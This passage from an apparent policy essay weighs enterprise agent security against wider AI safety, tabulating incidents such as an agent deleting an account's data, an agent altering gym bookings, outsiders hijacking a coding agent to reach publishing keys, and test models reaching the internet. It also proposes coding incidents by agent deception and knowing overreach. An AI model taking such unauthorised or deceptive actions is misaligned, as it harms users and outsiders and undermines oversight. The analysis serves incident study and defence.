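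Enterprise security contributes to resilience when it makes a company harder to break into and quicker to recover. But a company has the strongest reason to prevent losses it would bear itself. If the invoice agent leaks a supplier's bank details, much of the harm may fall on the supplier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, services that run models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Some resilience measures need less government intervention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses proposals that don't depend on restricting what AI companies may release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

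Resilience can also conflict with safeguards inside models. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first used commercial models to analyse the records. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to an open model on its own servers, and advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident.

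Kapoor and colleagues give strong reasons to spend more on resilience, but less evidence about how much harm it would prevent. When they announced their position, they also announced a new research organisation that will study the question. Their view relies on institutions having time to adapt. They think human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society, and their first tests found that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research well enough to satisfy expert reviewers. METR's findings on the speed of progress cast some doubt on whether institutions will have that time. Resilience can't undo some harms, such as the disclosure of medical records, so it works best alongside controls that prevent them.

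### Records that would settle the question

Incident records coded by cause would do more to settle the dispute than another total like the one Axios reported. A rough version for the cases above, with two from earlier sections, might look like this:

| Incident | Setting | Outside attacker? | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Ordinary use | None reported | The booking system accepted the changes |
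| PocketOS deletion | Ordinary use | No | One key gave access to the whole account |
| Unauthorised version of Cline | Ordinary use | Yes | Outsiders could take control of an agent and reach publishing keys |
| Hugging Face break-in | Developer's test | No | Isolation failed, with production safeguards off |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Tests by a partner | No | A mistake left internet access on |
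| Mythos 5 exercise | Government test | No | Testers had allowed internet access |

In the three cases from ordinary use, familiar limits on access would probably have prevented most of the harm, whether or not there was an attacker. This supports the argument for controls outside the model. The other incidents all happened in tests with some safeguards turned off, where no customer's controls applied. They support the argument that securing enterprise agents makes only a partial contribution to wider AI safety. All of these are cases that somebody noticed and published, so they can't show what is typical.

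A proper record would also include which controls were on, which one stopped the agent, who was harmed and how capable the model was. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) offers a useful addition by plotting incidents according to how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Coding whether an agent acted knowingly is difficult. Reviewers can't place the gym assistant on the second scale without evidence that the model had recognised the booking rule, and an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Two independent reviewers should therefore code each case, and they should be able to record the cause as unknown.

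Such data should look different depending on which of the competing views is right. If limits outside the model stop misaligned agents about as often as they stop deceived ones, and this holds for each new generation of models, securing enterprise agents contributes a great deal to safety. If those limits stop a shrinking share of agents as models improve, or if the most serious incidents keep happening inside laboratories, the contribution is partial. Kapoor and colleagues' case would be strongest if most of the harm fell on outsiders whose own systems could have prevented it.

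Researchers would need only about 200 comparable incidents from each generation of models to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of incidents that outside limits stop. Tens of thousands of episodes would be ample if developers recorded them consistently. Researchers would also need to know the number of agents and tasks in each setting, or they could mistake growth in deployment for growth in misbehaviour.

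AI laboratories are already developing part of this system internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people oversee its agents, and describes plans for outside evaluators to work inside the company and report incidents. Ordinary companies that deploy agents have no equivalent. If an invoice agent paid the wrong supplier without any attacker being involved, the company might record the payment as a clerical error, and the model's developer might never hear of it.
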